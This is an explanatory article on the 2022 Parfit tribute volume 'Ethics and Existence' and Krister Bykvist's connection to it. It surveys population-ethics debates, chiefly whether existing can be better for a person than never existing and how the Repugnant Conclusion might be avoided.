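# "Ethics and Existence: The Legacy of Derek Parfit" (2022) and Krister Bykvist's connection with it

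## What is the book, and what did Krister Bykvist have to do with it?

*Ethics and Existence: The Legacy of Derek Parfit* is a collection of twenty new essays on population ethics, published by Oxford University Press in 2022 in honour of the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017). Population ethics is the study of how to judge choices that affect who will exist, how many will exist and how well they will live. According to Oxford's blurb, many people think that no other moral philosopher of the past hundred years or more was as good as Parfit. Jonathan Dancy is more restrained in the British Academy's memoir *Derek Parfit* (2020), ranking him among the three or four most respected in his time.

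Jeff McMahan, Tim Campbell, James Goodrich and Ketan Ramakrishnan edited *Ethics and Existence*. Krister Bykvist, a philosopher at Stockholm University, neither edited the book nor wrote a chapter for it, but Hilary Greaves and John Cusbert spend a section of chapter 3 answering one of his arguments about whether existing can be better for a person than never existing. His Stockholm colleague Gustaf Arrhenius wrote chapter 16 but was not an editor. Bykvist and Arrhenius edited a different book, *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics* (2022), with Campbell and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns.

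*Ethics and Existence* is the second book in a set of three. When *Principles and Persons* came out in 2021, McMahan, Campbell and colleagues planned two collections of philosophical essays and one volume of intellectual biography and memoir. *Principles and Persons*, the first collection, has the same four editors and covers personal identity, attitudes to time, the nature of well-being and other themes from Parfit's work. Oxford published the biographical volume, *Derek Parfit: His Life and Thought*, in 2025, with McMahan (2025) as its only editor. Its contributors include Parfit's widow, his sister and many of his closest friends.

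### What population ethics asks

Philosophers and economists have long argued over how a society should divide its benefits and burdens. In an interview about the Handbook, published by the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, Arrhenius compares this to cutting a cake. Up to the 1970s, he says, the theories all assumed a fixed number of people sharing the cake. But our choices help determine how many people there will be. They also determine which people will exist, because different policies lead different couples to meet and have children.

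To compare populations, philosophers assign each life a well-being level, which represents how good the life is for the person living it. The level is positive if the life is worth living and negative if it is not. When the outcomes being compared have the same number of people, ranking them by total well-being gives the same order as ranking them by average well-being, because the average is the total divided by that number.

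When the number of people varies, ranking populations by total well-being and ranking them by average well-being can give different results. *Population Ethics*, a chapter in an online introduction to utilitarianism, compares 100 people at level 10 with 200 people at level 5. Both populations have a total of 1,000, so they are equally good according to totalism, the view that the better population is the one with the greater sum of well-being. Anyone who goes by the average prefers the 100 people. A theorist who had considered only fixed populations would never have needed to choose between these rules.

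Totalism also implies that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, ten billion people at level 100 have a total well-being of one trillion. A trillion and one people at level 1 have a total of one trillion and one, so on this view the second population is better.

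Choices that affect who will exist raise a moral problem even when the number of people stays the same. Arrhenius illustrates it with John Stuart Mill's Harm Principle, which lets people do what they want as long as they harm nobody else. Suppose one generation squanders its resources, and the next has lives barely worth living. Had the first generation been careful, the same number of people would have had fantastic lives. Most of us think the careless generation did something very wrong. But careful planning would have brought different people into the world, and those who now exist would never have been born. Their lives are worth living, if only just, so it sounds absurd to say that creating them harmed them. If it didn't harm them, the Harm Principle permits the waste.

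Any theory on which every wrong needs a victim runs into the same difficulty as Mill's. The non-identity problem is the difficulty of saying what is wrong with a choice that leads to worse-off people who would not have existed if we had chosen otherwise. Finneron-Burns points out in the same interview that dismissing the problem could lead us to conclude that we need not bother about climate change, because the people who suffer from it would not exist if we had acted. She calls this position controversial, which is an understatement.

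Parfit worked out both problems in Part Four of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to Oxford's blurb, philosophers had hardly discussed such questions before Parfit began writing about them in the 1970s. In a passage of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) reprinted by the blog Crooked Timber (2023), William MacAskill acknowledges a brief discussion among the early utilitarians and their critics in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and sporadic attention afterwards, but he still treats 1984 as the turning point. Arrhenius still recommends that beginners start with Part Four, and Finneron-Burns thinks they can follow it with no background.

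Parfit wanted a general theory of what makes one population better than another, but each candidate in Part Four seemed to have some consequence that was hard to believe. Many people in the field now think that no satisfactory theory exists, as Campbell said in the Institute for Futures Studies' *New book to further the legacy of Derek Parfit*. Parfit kept looking, and late in life he placed his hopes in the idea that some populations are only roughly comparable in value.

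Oxford's description of McMahan's volume lists abortion, genetic screening, meat eating, climate change, reparations for historical injustice and proportionality in war among the issues that we cannot properly understand without population ethics. The connections are real, though a publisher has reason to emphasize them. Reparations, for example, raise the non-identity problem about past events. Most of the people alive today whose ancestors suffered a great injustice would not exist if history had gone differently, so it is hard to say that the injustice left them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

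### The Handbook, and Bykvist's own work

The two books are easy to mix up. They have the same publisher, year and subject, and Campbell helped to edit both. Nine authors write in both, sometimes on nearly the same topic. Ruth Chang, for example, wrote "How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion" for *Ethics and Existence* and "How Not to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion" for the Handbook. McMahan, the first-named editor of the Parfit volume, also has a chapter in the Handbook.

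Their purposes differ, though. *Ethics and Existence* is a tribute, and its authors mostly build on Parfit's work without commenting on it. Jacob Nebel, for instance, notes that his chapter, *Totalism without Repugnance*, draws on a thesis that Parfit supervised, but the theory in it is Nebel's own. Among the exceptions, Arrhenius gives a detailed criticism of Parfit's last attempt at a general theory, and S. J. Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, review everything Parfit wrote on the subject and argue that it already contains the pieces of a successful theory.

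The Handbook surveys the field, with a long introduction for newcomers, and also aims to give policy-makers some guidance. Arrhenius, Bykvist and colleagues arranged its twenty-six chapters in three parts. "Ways Out of the Paradoxes" covers proposed solutions to problems such as the Repugnant Conclusion. "Philosophical and Methodological Assumptions" considers whether such problems arise from a premise that everyone has taken for granted. The ten chapters of "Applications" include Sarah Conly on overpopulation and individual responsibility, Julia Mosquera on disability, and Axel Gosseries and Tim Meijers on animal populations. *Ethics and Existence* has no real counterpart to this part, so the Handbook is more useful to a reader who wants to know how population ethics bears on climate policy. *Ethics and Existence* is usually the better choice for a long argument about one of Parfit's puzzles,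 although the Handbook too consists of original work and its editors did not try to make the authors agree.

Bykvist wrote chapter 13 of the Handbook, "Evaluative Uncertainty and Population Ethics", which combines his two main interests. He is Professor of Practical Philosophy at Stockholm University and a research leader at the Institute for Futures Studies. After a year as a lecturer in Cambridge, he taught at Oxford from 2001 to 2013 as a fellow of Jesus College. He says most of his research deals with uncertainty and change in values and norms, including our responsibility to future generations, the nature of value and well-being, and the use of impossibility theorems in ethics. These theorems prove that no theory can meet all of a set of attractive conditions.

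Bykvist's best-known work on uncertainty is probably *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which he wrote with MacAskill and Toby Ord. People often have to act without knowing which moral view is right, and one of the book's opening examples is the ethics of bringing new people into existence. Earlier writers had studied decisions under factual uncertainty in great detail but had mostly neglected moral uncertainty. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that moral uncertainty has its own norms, which depend on the nature of a person's moral beliefs. MacAskill also contributed to *Ethics and Existence*, writing about Parfit's suggestion that we live at the most important time in human history.

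Bykvist is also linked to the book through the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, which runs a research programme on climate ethics and future generations. Arrhenius leads the programme, Bykvist and Göran Duus-Otterström co-lead it, and many of the contributors to *Ethics and Existence* belong to it. At least one chapter appeared in the programme's working papers before Oxford published it. This was Greaves and Cusbert's "Comparing Existence and Non-Existence", in which they disagree with Bykvist, and it is in the third volume of *Studies on climate ethics and future generations* (2021). Two of the book's editors also had ties to Stockholm: Campbell worked at the Institute, and Goodrich was a doctoral student at both Rutgers and Stockholm University. Of the other two, McMahan held a chair at Oxford, and Ramakrishnan was studying law at Yale and philosophy at Oxford.

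Bykvist has continued to write about related problems. In 2024 he reviewed *The Existence Puzzles* by M. A. Roberts, who has a chapter in each of the two books. Bykvist (2024) opens with Jan Narveson's slogan that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people", and describes Roberts's theory as an attempt to combine that neutrality with the demand that we produce the best consequences.

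### The twenty chapters

McMahan and the other editors sorted the essays into four parts. Part I is "Causing People to Exist and the Non-Identity Problem". The title of its first chapter refers to the Asymmetry, the common belief that we have a reason not to create someone who would be miserable but no matching reason to create someone who would be happy.

1. "The Asymmetry", by Ralf Bader
2. "The Value and Probabilities of Existence", by M. A. Roberts
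3. "Comparing Existence and Non-Existence", by Hilary Greaves and John Cusbert
4. "The Impure Non-Identity Problem", by Patrick Tomlin
5. "Abortion and the Non-Identity Problem", by Elizabeth Harman
6. "A Partial Solution to the Non-Identity Problem", by Andrew McGee and Julian Savulescu, on people who regret that they were born

Part II, "The Repugnant Conclusion, Future Generations, and Extinction", is the longest. "Box ethics" is a joke about the field's diagrams, in which the width of a box stands for the number of people and its height for their well-being. Theory X was Parfit's name for the general theory he was looking for.

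7. "Population Ethics Forty Years On: Some Lessons Learned from 'Box Ethics'", by Larry Temkin
8. "Totalism without Repugnance", by Jacob M. Nebel
9. "Context-Dependent Betterness and the Mere Addition Paradox", by Johann Frick
10. "Saving Posterity from a Worse Fate", by Niko Kolodny
11. "Against Large Number Scepticism", by Andreas L. Mogensen
12. "Are We Living at the Hinge of History?", by William MacAskill
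13. "On Theory X and What Matters Most", by S. J. Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek

Part III, "Evaluative Imprecision, Incommensurability, and Vagueness in Value", starts from Parfit's late idea of rough comparability. The title of its last chapter refers to a sorites, an argument that reaches an unwelcome conclusion through many small, harmless-looking steps, as when someone removes a heap of sand one grain at a time.

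14. "How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion", by Ruth Chang
15. "Can Parfit's Appeal to Incommensurabilities in Value Block the Continuum Argument...?", by Wlodek Rabinowicz, on a step-by-step argument for the Repugnant Conclusion
16. "Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision", by Gustaf Arrhenius
17. "On Evaluative Imprecision", by Teruji Thomas
18. "Sorites on What Matters", by Theron Pummer

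The last two chapters make up Part IV, "Prioritarianism in Population Ethics". Otsuka explains in *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility* that prioritarianism is the view that a gain in well-being of a given size matters more morally the worse off the person who receives it is. Parfit applied this view only to cases in which the same people exist whatever we do. Otsuka argues in chapter 19 that this restriction has no plausible rationale.

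19. "Prioritarianism, Population Ethics, and Competing Claims", by Michael Otsuka
20. "Quarantining Prioritarianism", by Shlomi Segall

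## Can it be better for a person to exist than never to exist?

The non-identity problem is hard mainly because it conflicts with an attractive idea, the person-affecting principle, which holds that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for some possible person. Suppose we made the best-off members of a society worse off and benefited nobody. This would reduce inequality, but it surely wouldn't make things better overall. The person-affecting principle explains why, since the change would be better for no one.

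Greaves and Cusbert test the principle on two worlds in their chapter. In world C, everyone has extremely high well-being. World D has the same number of people, none of whom exist in C, and their lives are barely worth living.

1. C is better than D only if it is better for some possible person.
2. C is not better for the people in D, whose lives are worth living and who do not exist in C.
3. C is better for the people in C only if existing can be better for a person than never existing.
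4. Existing cannot be better for a person than never existing.

It follows that C is not better than D, which is very hard to believe. Arrhenius (2015), in *The Affirmative Answer to the Existential Question and the Person Affecting Restriction*, describes a case that is even harder to accept, in which the people in the worse future have hellish lives. If we cannot compare existing with never existing, the principle implies that a future of bliss is no better than a future of hell, provided that different people live in each and the choice makes no difference to us.

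Anyone who thinks C is better must give up premise 1 or premise 4. Parfit was willing to give up premise 1. In one of his cases, a 14-year-old girl has a child now and gives it a bad start in life. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that one a better start. Tomlin (2022) explains in *The Impure Non-Identity Problem* that Parfit held the No Difference View, on which it makes no moral difference whether a choice makes someone worse off or causes a worse-off person to exist instead of a better-off one. On that view, the girl has the same reason to wait as she would have if the same child would benefit.

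Premise 4 divides comparativists, who think existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing, from anti-comparativists, who think the two cannot be compared in value for a person. According to full comparativism, existence is better than non-existence for anyone with a positive well-being level, worse for anyone with a negative level, and equally good for anyone at zero. Full anti-comparativists think that two worlds are incomparable for a person unless she exists in both. Both views have some intuitive support. Someone with a good life may think she is lucky to have been born, but if she had never existed, she wouldn't have been there to miss anything. The answer matters because comparativism would save the person-affecting principle but make the Repugnant Conclusion harder to resist.

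### Why Bykvist rejects the comparison

In "The Benefits of Coming into Existence" (2007), Bykvist accepts that we can benefit or harm people by creating them, but only in the sense that we can create things that are good or bad for them. If a child has loving parents and a happy life, these are good for her, but she is not better off than if she had never existed, because nothing has value for someone who does not exist.

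In *Persson's Merely Possible Persons* (2020), Bykvist and Campbell distinguish having a neutral value from having no value. They think the two are confused in the argument that non-existence has zero value for a person, so that a good life is better than never existing and a bad life is worse. Zero degrees is a temperature and can be compared with ten degrees, but something that has no temperature is neither colder nor warmer than anything.

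Bykvist and Campbell criticise Ingmar Persson's argument in *Inclusive Ethics* (2017) that never existing is worse for a merely possible being than a good life would be. Persson starts from two supposedly incontestable premises. The first is that nothing is good or bad for a being that never exists. The second is that it is worse for a being if this is a fact than if it is a fact that its life is good on the whole. Bykvist and Campbell point out that this compares two facts that can't both obtain. They repair the argument by comparing non-existence itself with a good existence, but the repaired version works only if non-existence has some value for the merely possible being. Persson treats anything that is neither good nor bad for a being as neutral for it. On that definition, the truth that 2 + 2 = 4 would have neutral value for you, but it more plausibly has no value for you at all.

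Persson also has to assume that there are merely possible beings. Bykvist and Campbell reply that even if the pope could have two children, it doesn't follow that there are, in any sense, two merely possible children of the pope. But suppose there are such beings, and consider Tommy, a child with a painful condition whose life is utterly miserable. If he had never existed, would one of these merely possible beings have been Tommy? If so, something with no location and no causal powers could have been a flesh-and-blood boy, which they find implausible. If not, we can't learn what would have been better for Tommy from how things go for that being.

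The point about Tommy is damaging to Persson, but a comparativist who makes no use of merely possible beings can ignore it. The claim about value is that one thing can be better for a person than another only when both have value for her, just as one thing can be taller than another only when both have a height. If that is true, it is a problem for all comparativists, whatever they think about merely possible beings.

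### Broome's argument, and the trouble with Connie

The philosopher John Broome stated the best-known argument against comparativism in 1999. If it were better for a person to live than never to have lived, then never having lived would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been no "her" for it to be worse for. Greaves and Cusbert call this the Metaphysical Argument and find two premises in it.

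- Limited Invariance: if A can be better for a person than B, then it would be better for her both if A obtained and if B obtained.
- Ontological Commitment: necessarily, if A is better for a person than B, that person exists.

Suppose that a world in which Peggy lives is better for her than a world in which she doesn't. The first premise implies that this would still be true if the world without her were the actual one. The second implies that she would then have to exist in that world, which is a contradiction. So one world can be better for a person than another only if she exists in both.

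Many anti-comparativists seem to hold their view because of this argument, but Greaves and Cusbert show that the argument can't support it. In their example, Connie exists in worlds A and B, with a well-being level of 20 in A and 10 in B, but she does not exist in the actual world. Comparativists and anti-comparativists agree that A is better for Connie than B. Because there is no Connie, the argument's premise, Ontological Commitment, implies that A isn't better for her, which contradicts anti-comparativism.

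Greaves and Cusbert also see no reason to accept Limited Invariance that isn't also a reason to think that comparisons like "A is better for Connie than B" are true at every possible world or at none. Given Ontological Commitment, this comparison is false at the actual world, so it would have to be false at A and at B as well. The same goes for everyone whose existence is not necessary. One of the premises must therefore be rejected, because otherwise no world would ever be better for any of us than any other.

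In *The Value of Existence* (2015), Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz give up the first. They take "better for" to be a relation between a person and two states of affairs, and the relation can hold only if all three exist. If Peggy actually exists and has a good life, her existence can be better for her than her non-existence. Her non-existence is then worse for her, since "worse" is the converse of "better". But if she had never existed, one of the three would have been missing, so her non-existence would not have been worse for her. This blocks Broome's inference from the claim that non-existence is worse for Peggy to the claim that it would have been worse for her if she had never existed.

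The drawback is that what is better for whom depends on who exists. Arrhenius compares a future in which everyone has an excellent life with one that contains the same excellent lives plus many hellish ones. If the first future is the actual one, the people with hellish lives don't exist, so there is nobody for whom the first future is better. If the person-affecting principle counts only people who actually exist, it then implies that the first future isn't better. Arrhenius adapts a revision by Nils Holtug, which requires only that the better outcome would be better for someone who would exist if one or the other outcome obtained. Greaves and Cusbert find revisions of this kind reasonably elegant, but they think Ontological Commitment is false, which would make such revisions unnecessary.

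Other defenders of comparison disagree about how much to claim. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, in *On the social and personal value of existence* (2015), argue that never existing can be worse even for someone who never exists. *Glad to be alive* (2023) defends the more modest claim that existing can be better than never existing for a person who does exist.

### Comparing lives

Ontological Commitment looks undeniable because it seems that what does not exist can't have properties. Greaves and Cusbert reply that some properties don't require existence. If Tom had never existed, Ameena's house would have been free of him, and nobody would deny this on the grounds that there would have been no Tom. But the grammar of sentences like this is misleading. It suggests a relation between the house and Tom, when the sentence really describes an absence. Greaves and Cusbert therefore need to explain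 how "better for" could be misleading in a similar way.

Greaves and Cusbert begin their explanation with the example of Inaaya, who has never eaten beans and never will. Her father tells her that beans are good for her, and he may well be right, because he means roughly that her health would improve if she ate them. Similarly, "A is better for Connie than B" means that the way things would go for Connie if A obtained is better than the way things would go for her if B obtained. Greaves and Cusbert call these ways "lives" and identify them with very detailed properties. On their Lives Account, the basic betterness relation holds between two lives and does not include the person, so a life at level 20 is better than one at level 10 whether or not Connie exists.

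Peggy might never have existed, so the Lives Account has to include what they call a null life, though they concede that nobody can live one. Comparativism is true if null lives rank below lives worth living and above lives worth not living, while anti-comparativism is true if null lives have no place in the ranking. The Lives Account is compatible with both views, so the choice between them is an ethical question.

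### Does the answer to Bykvist succeed?

The account conflicts with an assumption that most writers on the subject make tacitly. As far as Greaves and Cusbert know, only Bykvist has offered an argument for it. In the 2007 paper he takes "good for" and "better for" at face value, as genuine relations between states of affairs and actual persons, because this gives a neat explanation of why certain inferences are valid. Greaves and Cusbert consider two inferences, replacing Bykvist's "me" with "Krister". Both start from the premise that exercise is better for Krister than binge drinking:

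1. Therefore something is better for him than binge drinking.
2. Therefore exercise is better than binge drinking for someone.

The first is Bykvist's own example, and they agree that it is valid. On the Lives Account, its premise concerns pairs of similar, nearby worlds. Krister exercises and doesn't binge drink in one world, does the reverse in the other, and has a better life in the first. The conclusion is that some property could take the place of exercising in the premise. Exercising is such a property, so the conclusion follows.

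They adapt the second inference from another of his examples, "Exercise is good for me. So, there is someone for whom exercise is good." They deny that the adapted inference is valid unless "someone" includes merely possible people. When Connie replaces Krister, the premise can be true although no such person exists.

Greaves and Cusbert's answer to the first inference works, but their answer to the second is weaker. Bykvist offers such inferences as evidence about what "better for" means, and they reject this evidence by relying on the account it was supposed to test. Someone who finds the inference obviously valid gets little independent reason to change her mind. Greaves and Cusbert also set aside the word "me" as irrelevant, when they might have done better to keep it. Anyone who says "exercise is good for me" exists, so the inference can never take a speaker from a truth to a falsehood.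 This could explain why it sounds valid even if the Lives Account is right.

Greaves and Cusbert also leave open a problem that Bykvist and Rabinowicz put to them. Suppose someone says that Peggy decides to stay in although it would be better for her to go out. The one who decides is a person, and the second half of the sentence seems to be about that same person, but the Lives Account interprets that half as being about lives. Greaves and Cusbert hope that the account can deal with this but don't show how. So their reply probably succeeds as a defence, since Bykvist's examples don't refute the Lives Account, but it gives no strong reason to abandon his simpler reading. They also note that Bykvist was spelling out a presupposition of his paper and may not regard it as beyond question.

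Anti-comparativists also argue that one world is better for a person than another only if she has a higher well-being level in it, and that she has no well-being level, not even zero, in a world where she doesn't exist. This argument, which Greaves and Cusbert treat more briefly, avoids the problem with Connie, who has a level in both A and B. Greaves and Cusbert answer that it begs the question, because a comparativist can say that having zero well-being, like being absent from Ameena's house, doesn't require existence. They add that nobody has argued that it does, but Bykvist and Campbell argue this by comparing well-being with temperature. Their comparison isn't conclusive, since value may not behave like temperature, but it makes anti-comparativism more defensible than the chapter suggests.

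Greaves and Cusbert claim only that nothing in general metaphysics or semantics rules out comparativism. They do not conclude that it is true, and they report that they lean in different directions on that question.

### Living with either answer

Anti-comparativists still have to explain why C is better than D, and why it is wrong to create someone who will be miserable. Bader takes up the second task in chapter 1, *The asymmetry*. If existing is never better for a person than not existing, we have no reason to create happy people for their own sake, which accounts for one half of the Asymmetry. But then it seems we have no reason against creating miserable people either. Bader responds by comparing a miserable life only with shorter versions of itself. Take a life that gets steadily worse from the start. The first half would be better than the whole, the first quarter would be better still,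 and so on towards no life at all. Someone who always ended the life as soon as that was better could never let it begin, because before any moment there is an earlier one at which she would already have ended it. Bader concludes that we should not start such a life. Always extending a happy life, by contrast, produces a long life.

The argument is ingenious, but it requires that lives have no first moment, and that every good in a life shrinks towards nothing as the life gets shorter. It is also unclear why parents, who have no such power over a life, should be bound by what an ideal agent with that power would do. Bader holds that populations of equal size are comparable whoever is in them, so he can rank C above D, but only by rejecting the usual person-affecting principle as too strong. On his view, populations of different sizes remain incomparable.

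In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel explores a view between the two camps, on which a miserable life is worse for a person than never existing but a happy life is not better. The view draws on an analogy with conditional desires, such as wanting to scratch your nose if it itches. An itch you can't scratch is worse than no itch, but you need not prefer an itch you can scratch to no itch. Similarly, lacking the goods of life might be bad for us only if we exist.

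Roberts, whose chapter is on the value and probabilities of existence, defends a related combination of views in another paper, published in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (Roussos and Bowman 2021). She counts never existing as a kind of loss, a reduction of someone's well-being to zero, but denies that making things better for a person by creating her makes things better overall. In reply to the objection that a better chance of existing sometimes makes things better, Roberts agrees that it can, in a certain way, but thinks that actually existing has no such effect. She argues that critics who use the non-identity problem against this position misuse the point about chances.

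Tomlin distinguishes two non-identity problems. The 14-year-old girl's case is pure, because the same act determines which child exists and gives that child a bad start. In an impure case, an act harms a child without determining which child exists. Suppose an officer orders 2,000 soldiers to lay one landmine each, and they do. Families leave the area and have different children than they otherwise would have, and years later each mine injures one of 2,000 such children. Without the order, none of these children would have existed, so the order made none of them worse off. But 1,000 mines would have been enough to make the families leave, so any one soldier could have refused without changing who was born. Each soldier therefore made a child worse off. If the officer had instead released all the mines by pressing a button, the same children would have been born and injured, but nobody would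 have made anyone worse off.

Tomlin thinks this may push us towards Parfit's No Difference View, since it is hard to believe that so much depends on the button. Philosophers who give extra weight to making people worse off could instead treat impure cases as somewhere between the pure ones and ordinary harm. Climate change is probably the most important real example. A whole society's emissions policy affects who will exist, but Broome thinks one person's lifetime emissions, about 800 tons of carbon dioxide, almost certainly leave someone worse off than they would have been.

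The remaining chapters in the first part of McMahan's collection deal with narrower questions. Harman applies the non-identity problem to abortion. Nebel cites Harman's earlier work for the idea that an act can wrong someone by harming her even if it doesn't leave her worse off overall. On that view, a person in a non-identity case could have a complaint that doesn't depend on comparing her existence with non-existence. McGee and Savulescu offer what they call a partial solution. Their subtitle, as McMahan lists it, refers to people who regret their birth and whose lives are "not subjectively worth living". The solution is presumably partial because most people in non-identity cases, including those Parfit had in mind, are glad to be alive.

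## Can the Repugnant Conclusion be avoided?

Totalism leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, as the earlier example of ten billion people at level 100 showed. Choosing other numbers doesn't help, because any positive amount, however small, will exceed any other if you add it to itself often enough. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) compares lives barely worth living to milk bottles with one drop in each. Enough of these bottles contain more milk than any given number of full ones.

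Giving up totalism is not enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because some much weaker principles also imply it. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, hold that the problem affects every moral theory on which welfare matters at least when other things are equal.

### Getting there without totalism

Start with ten people at level 100.

1. Add ten people at level 40, without affecting the first ten. The newcomers have lives worth living and nobody loses anything, so the outcome is better. This is Mere Addition.
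2. Move to twenty people who are all at 75. The average of the enlarged group was 70, so this raises the total from 1,400 to 1,500 and removes the inequality. The principle here is Non-Antiegalitarianism, that an equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average.
3. If the third population is better than the second, and the second is better than the first, then the third is better than the first. This is transitivity. So twenty people at 75 are better than ten people at 100.

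Repeating the steps adds twenty people at 25, which lowers the average to 50, and then puts all forty at 55. Each round doubles the population and lowers the level of well-being, and enough rounds lead to an enormous population with lives barely worth living.

In his own version of Mere Addition, Parfit claims only that the extra people don't make the outcome worse. This is easier to accept, but it weakens the argument, since "not worse than" may not be transitive. Making the original people slightly better off while adding the others strengthens the argument, because the first step is then clearly an improvement.

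Greaves and Cusbert point out that comparativists have a particular reason to accept the first step. If existing at level 40 is better for the ten newcomers than never existing, then adding them is better for ten people and worse for nobody. Under the Pareto principle, such a change makes things better, so comparativism and Pareto together imply Mere Addition. A comparativist could apply Pareto only to people who exist either way, but she would need a reason to ignore what she regards as a real benefit.

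### Parfit's last answer

Parfit rejected the usual ways of avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. Some philosophers say that a life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a critical level, set well above zero. If lives between zero and that level have no value either way, then it would be no worse if people with nearly good lives had lives barely worth living instead. If those lives have negative value, then enough nearly good lives would be worse than a smaller number of lives full of suffering. Others say that each extra good life adds less value than the one before, and that the total cannot exceed some limit. Parfit objected that nobody would say this about suffering, and that it is hard to justify treating happiness differently.

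His alternative combines two claims. The first is that every life worth living has a value that does not shrink as more people are added to the world. The second is that it is better for many people to have a high quality of life than for any number of people to have lives that are, in certain ways, much less good. These lesser lives lack the best things in life, such as art, science, deep love and friendship.

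These claims look contradictory. If the lesser lives keep adding value, their total should eventually overtake any fixed amount. Parfit answers that this assumes values are like positions on a line. He argues that when two things are very different in kind, there is no precise truth about how they compare. Perhaps neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, but they could not be *precisely* equal, and a slightly greater Bach need not have been greater than Einstein. Similarly, being a fairly successful writer might be no worse for you than being a doctor, and being a doctor might be no worse than being a slightly more successful writer, even though the first is worse than the third.

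Imprecision in comparisons of value gives Parfit a reply to what he calls the Continuum Argument, which reaches the Repugnant Conclusion through many small losses of quality, each outweighed by a large increase in the number of people. He says that the larger population is at most imprecisely as good as the one before. A chain of such comparisons doesn't show that the last population is as good as the first, let alone better.

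The argument from Mere Addition is harder for Parfit to answer. In his version, some number of people are at level 100. We raise them to 101 and add a million times as many people at 95, which he agrees is better. Then we put everyone at 99. To block the argument, Parfit has to deny that this second change is an improvement, although the original people lose only two levels each and a million times as many people gain four. He admits that this denial isn't plausible in itself, but argues that an argument fails if rejecting one of its premises is less implausible than accepting its conclusion. This standard is reasonable, but it gives someone who finds the Repugnant Conclusion only mildly troubling no independent reason to doubt that the second change is an improvement.

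Parfit mostly has in mind a drab population of very simple beings whose lives contain little that is good and nothing bad. He also describes, but sets aside, "Roller-Coaster Z", where everyone has things as good as those in the best lives, but also so much that is very bad that their lives are barely worth living. Arrhenius takes up the problem in chapter 16. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' summary, lives barely worth living might contain some of the best things, either thinly spread or mixed with extreme agony. The people living them might even prefer to have had only menial pleasures.

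This objection is serious because, to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, Parfit has to show that no population with lives barely worth living, however large, is better than the excellent one, and that includes roller-coaster populations. But a large enough roller-coaster population has more of the best things in total than the excellent population does, so their special value can't explain why the roller-coaster population isn't better. Parfit could give agony a special disvalue, but he would need to explain how the best things weigh against the worst, and he died before he had fully dealt with that. Fanciullo argues in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion* that the view has objectionable implications of its own.

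### Incommensurable, on a par, or indeterminate?

Defenders of the Continuum Argument can make the next population at each step as large as they like. Anyone who rejects a step must therefore accept a heavy commitment, namely that some population is not worse than a population of people whose lives are very slightly less good, however many of them there are.

In chapter 15, Rabinowicz asks whether incommensurability lets us avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. According to Chang's *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, Rabinowicz takes Parfit's imprecise equality to mean that neither population is better and they are not equally good. Blocking the argument this way has drawbacks, which Rabinowicz assesses, and the incommensurability has to persist however many people we add. In ordinary examples, a large enough improvement on one side ends it. Chang remarks that a mediocre musician and a mediocre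 physicist may be impossible to compare for creativity, but the comparison is easy if the physicist improves enough to become Einstein.

Chang, by contrast, calls two things incommensurable if no common unit measures them, which wouldn't stop one from being better. She also doubts that neighbouring populations are *incomparable*, meaning that no positive relation of value holds between them. A population and its successor, which has many more people with slightly worse lives, are both comparable with a third population that has the first's quality of life and the second's size. It would be strange if a small drop in quality alone made comparison impossible.

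Chang's own proposal is parity, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Soho and the Upper West Side might be on a par as places to live. They aren't equally good, because an extra coffee bar would improve the Upper West Side without making it better than Soho. Chang thinks that somewhere along the continuum each population is only on a par with the one before, so the argument doesn't reach the Repugnant Conclusion.

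Chang also argues that Parfit's solution is too narrow. In her example, a population starts with 1,000 people who have upper-class lives, and each step adds one person while slightly lowering everyone's quality of life. Each step may look like an improvement, but 1,050 people with lower-class lives don't seem better than the original 1,000. The special value of the best lives can't explain this, because a large enough number of lower-class lives plausibly would be better.

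According to Chang, one advantage of parity is that a large gain in numbers can still compensate for a small loss of quality. In her example, if you run out of vanilla and add orange essence, the cake may be no worse without being better or equally good. But "compensate" here means only that the result is comparable and not worse. Most people who are drawn to the Continuum Argument probably think that enough extra people would make the outcome *better*. Chang has to deny this at some point in the continuum, so parity must persist there however many people are added, and her cake example doesn't show why it would.

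In chapter 17, Thomas defends a third approach, that it is indeterminate whether some populations are better than their predecessors, much as it may be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Chang objects that we may settle indeterminate matters arbitrarily, but nobody should settle which of two worlds is better by flipping a coin. Thomas suggests that each way of making "better" precise picks out a real relation, so the choice isn't merely about words. Chang replies that choosing among those relations would still be arbitrary. Her objection works only if indeterminacy always permits an arbitrary choice, and some philosophers deny this when the stakes are high.

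### Keeping totalism

Nebel's solution, more surprisingly, is to keep totalism and change what we add up. He suggests that well-being has at least two dimensions, the important and the trivial. Friendship and knowledge might belong to the first, and mild pleasures to the second. An excellent life scores well on the important dimension, while a life barely worth living scores zero there and slightly above zero on the trivial one. We can add up each dimension separately, and no number of trivial goods increases the important total.

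If the important dimension always took priority, a single excellent life would be better than any number of lives barely worth living. Nebel finds this too extreme, so he sets a threshold on each dimension. Suppose the thresholds are 10 important units and 1,000 trivial ones.

- A gain of more than 10 important units outweighs any trivial loss.
- A gain of one important unit outweighs a trivial loss of less than 100.
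- If the trivial loss is 100 or more, that one-unit gain no longer makes the outcome better, but it doesn't make it worse either.

If we could spare a prisoner a few hours of torture or cure an enormous number of minor headaches, either choice would be permissible. But if we could spare her a year of torture, it would be wrong to cure the headaches instead.

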